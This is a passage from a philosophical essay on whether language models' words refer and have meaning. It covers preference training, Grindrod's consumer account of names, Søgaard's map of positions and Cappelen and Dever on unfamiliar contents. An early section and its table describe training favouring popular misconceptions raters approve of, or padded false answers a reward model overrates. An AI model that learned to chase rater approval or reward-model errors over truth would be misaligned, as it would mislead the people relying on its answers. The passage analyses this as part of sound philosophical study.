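If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the probability that the first is preferred is about 0.73. Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself, and the labels fix only how answers compare. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it reasonably close to its original behaviour.

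The final model could therefore learn to give true answers, answers that raters approve of, or answers that the reward model scores highly. These differ in cases like the following:

| Answer | True? | Would raters prefer it? | High reward score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clearly explained | yes | yes | yes |
| A popular misconception | no | yes | yes |
| Correct, but looks wrong to raters | yes | no | no |
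| False and padded, but a kind of answer the reward model overrates | no | no | yes |

Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between a true answer and a false one, and choose the false one 100 times because they share a misconception. *Being true* fits 900 of the labels, while *being what these raters would approve of* fits all 1,000. As with the prejudiced assessors, the result depends on the cutoff for the score.

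Suppose the reward model reproduces only 950 of the raters' 1,000 choices. The language model receives only the reward model's scores, not the raters' labels, so *scoring well with the reward model* fits its feedback perfectly. On the labels-only reading, the feedback may therefore favour the reward model's mistakes too. Direct preference optimisation uses the raters' choices without a separate reward model. So the labels-only reading, taken literally, implies that two methods developers use for the same purpose could fix different properties.

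Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids these problems by assuming that the judges rank answers purely by their truth. Real raters can do this only as far as they know the truth, so Coelho Mollo's later worry about what training selects for also applies here.

Preference labels also differ from SmartCredit's in that raters sort answers into better and worse, while SmartCredit's assessors sorted applicants into high and low risk. The assessors' labels could therefore tie "high risk" to a property of applicants. A preference for "Your skin is red" over "Your skin is blue" can reward the model for accuracy, but the rater can judge that accuracy only by reading the sentences as English. Because the rater must already understand "red", the preference label can't be what first gave the word its meaning.

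Some newer systems get feedback that depends less on anyone's reading. In a more recent article, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models that control robots, including Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these models on images, language and records of the robot's movements. Some internal states survive training because they help the system choose actions that change the world in a certain way. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that adding a camera or a robot body is not enough, because a model that receives images may still have learned only about patterns of pixels.

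### Words that already had meanings

A model's words may not need training to give them meaning. Grindrod argues that theories of how *mental* states get their content are the wrong place to start. A chatbot uses words that already had meanings before anyone built it.

Grindrod first adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, in which a community associates a body of information with each name. *Producers* add to this information through direct contact with whoever or whatever has the name, while *consumers* use the name by relying on information that others have supplied. The people who knew Aristotle were producers, and everyone who uses his name today is a consumer. A language model has stored much of the information associated with names, so Grindrod thinks it can be a consumer too. Unlike us, it is never a producer of any name.

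Evans still required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, and Grindrod drops this requirement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that nothing then determines whether a use of "bank" is about rivers or money. Grindrod suggests that the rest of the conversation might determine this. Intentions may also be needed to establish a language's conventions but not each time someone follows them.

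Grindrod also draws on Millikan's theory, on which a word belongs to a family of uses that people keep repeating because doing so benefits both speakers and hearers. A new use has the family's meaning if this history helps to explain why it occurred. The history helps to explain why a language model prints "red", because the model learned where to use the word from people who were using it for that benefit. It doesn't help to explain a sentence that an ant happens to trace in the sand. Grindrod thinks it also doesn't help to explain the output of a program that chooses each word based only on the word before, since the program's analysis of how people use words is too shallow.

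In pretraining, a label such as "red" is both the right answer in a prediction exercise and a word that somebody used to describe something. The model's probability for "red" can therefore be a prediction about text, while the word "red" in its output means the color, as it did for the people who wrote the text. If so, a chatbot's statement about Sydney is about the city and can be false.

Søgaard places such views on a map of five existing positions and argues for a sixth:

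| What the position allows | Do plain language models refer to things? | Do chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of symbols, with no meaning | no | no |
| Meaning only through relations between words | no | no |
| Reference through an internal structure that matches the world | yes | yes |
| Reference through links to human speakers | yes | yes |
| Reference only through human feedback | no | yes |
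| Reference through both internal structure and outside links | yes | yes |

Søgaard puts Cappelen and Dever in the fourth group, and Butlin, along with Coelho Mollo and Millière, in the fifth. Coelho Mollo and Millière fit less well there now, since they allow in their revised paper that some plain language models can have states about the world.

Søgaard thinks the fourth position is too generous. Suppose two models learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door". One links "door" with slamming and the other links it with Benny. Both have the same connection to human speakers, yet the first seems to understand the word better. But a speaker can use a word with its ordinary meaning without understanding it well. The student who thought that Peano proved Gödel's theorem was badly misinformed about Peano but still referred to him. The objection is stronger against a model that has learned only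 to put a capital letter after a full stop. Grindrod's account excludes such a model because the model has not stored the information that goes with any name.

### Contents unlike ours

Cappelen and Dever warned in 2024 that printing a sentence is not enough to mean it. This also applies to GPT-3, which learned from text collected by Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Cappelen and Dever suggest that how the archive extracts and stores text might help determine what "snow is white" means when GPT-3 produces it. GPT-3's sentences might even lack truth conditions and instead express something like a constraint on probabilities.

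Cappelen and Dever offer these only as possibilities, and the first is hard to accept for a chatbot's replies. They say that a theory of content should make sense of what we use content for. People use the sentence "snow is white" to learn about snow, and they correct it if it turns out to be false. Neither practice would make sense if the sentence's meaning depended on how an archive stores web pages.

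A system seems more likely to represent something unfamiliar to us when it isn't repeating our words. In another of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. A program searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and finds a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. We have no word for this factor. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that language models' internal states track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept.

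People could still introduce a word for such a factor, say "gloobish". Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of doing this. If "gloobish" means "having whatever feature the program picks out when its red light flashes", anyone can use the word, but they learn nothing more about the feature from it. If it stands for the feature itself, people can share the program's content, but only once their word is connected to that feature in the right way. Where this isn't possible, they might look for a human concept that is close enough to be useful.

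The simplest-property formula could allow for such contents, but not if we measure simplicity by the vocabulary of the people who supplied the labels. *Gloobish* might be simple for the program but take pages to describe in English. On that measure, the formula would instead select almost any familiar property that fitted the data tolerably well.
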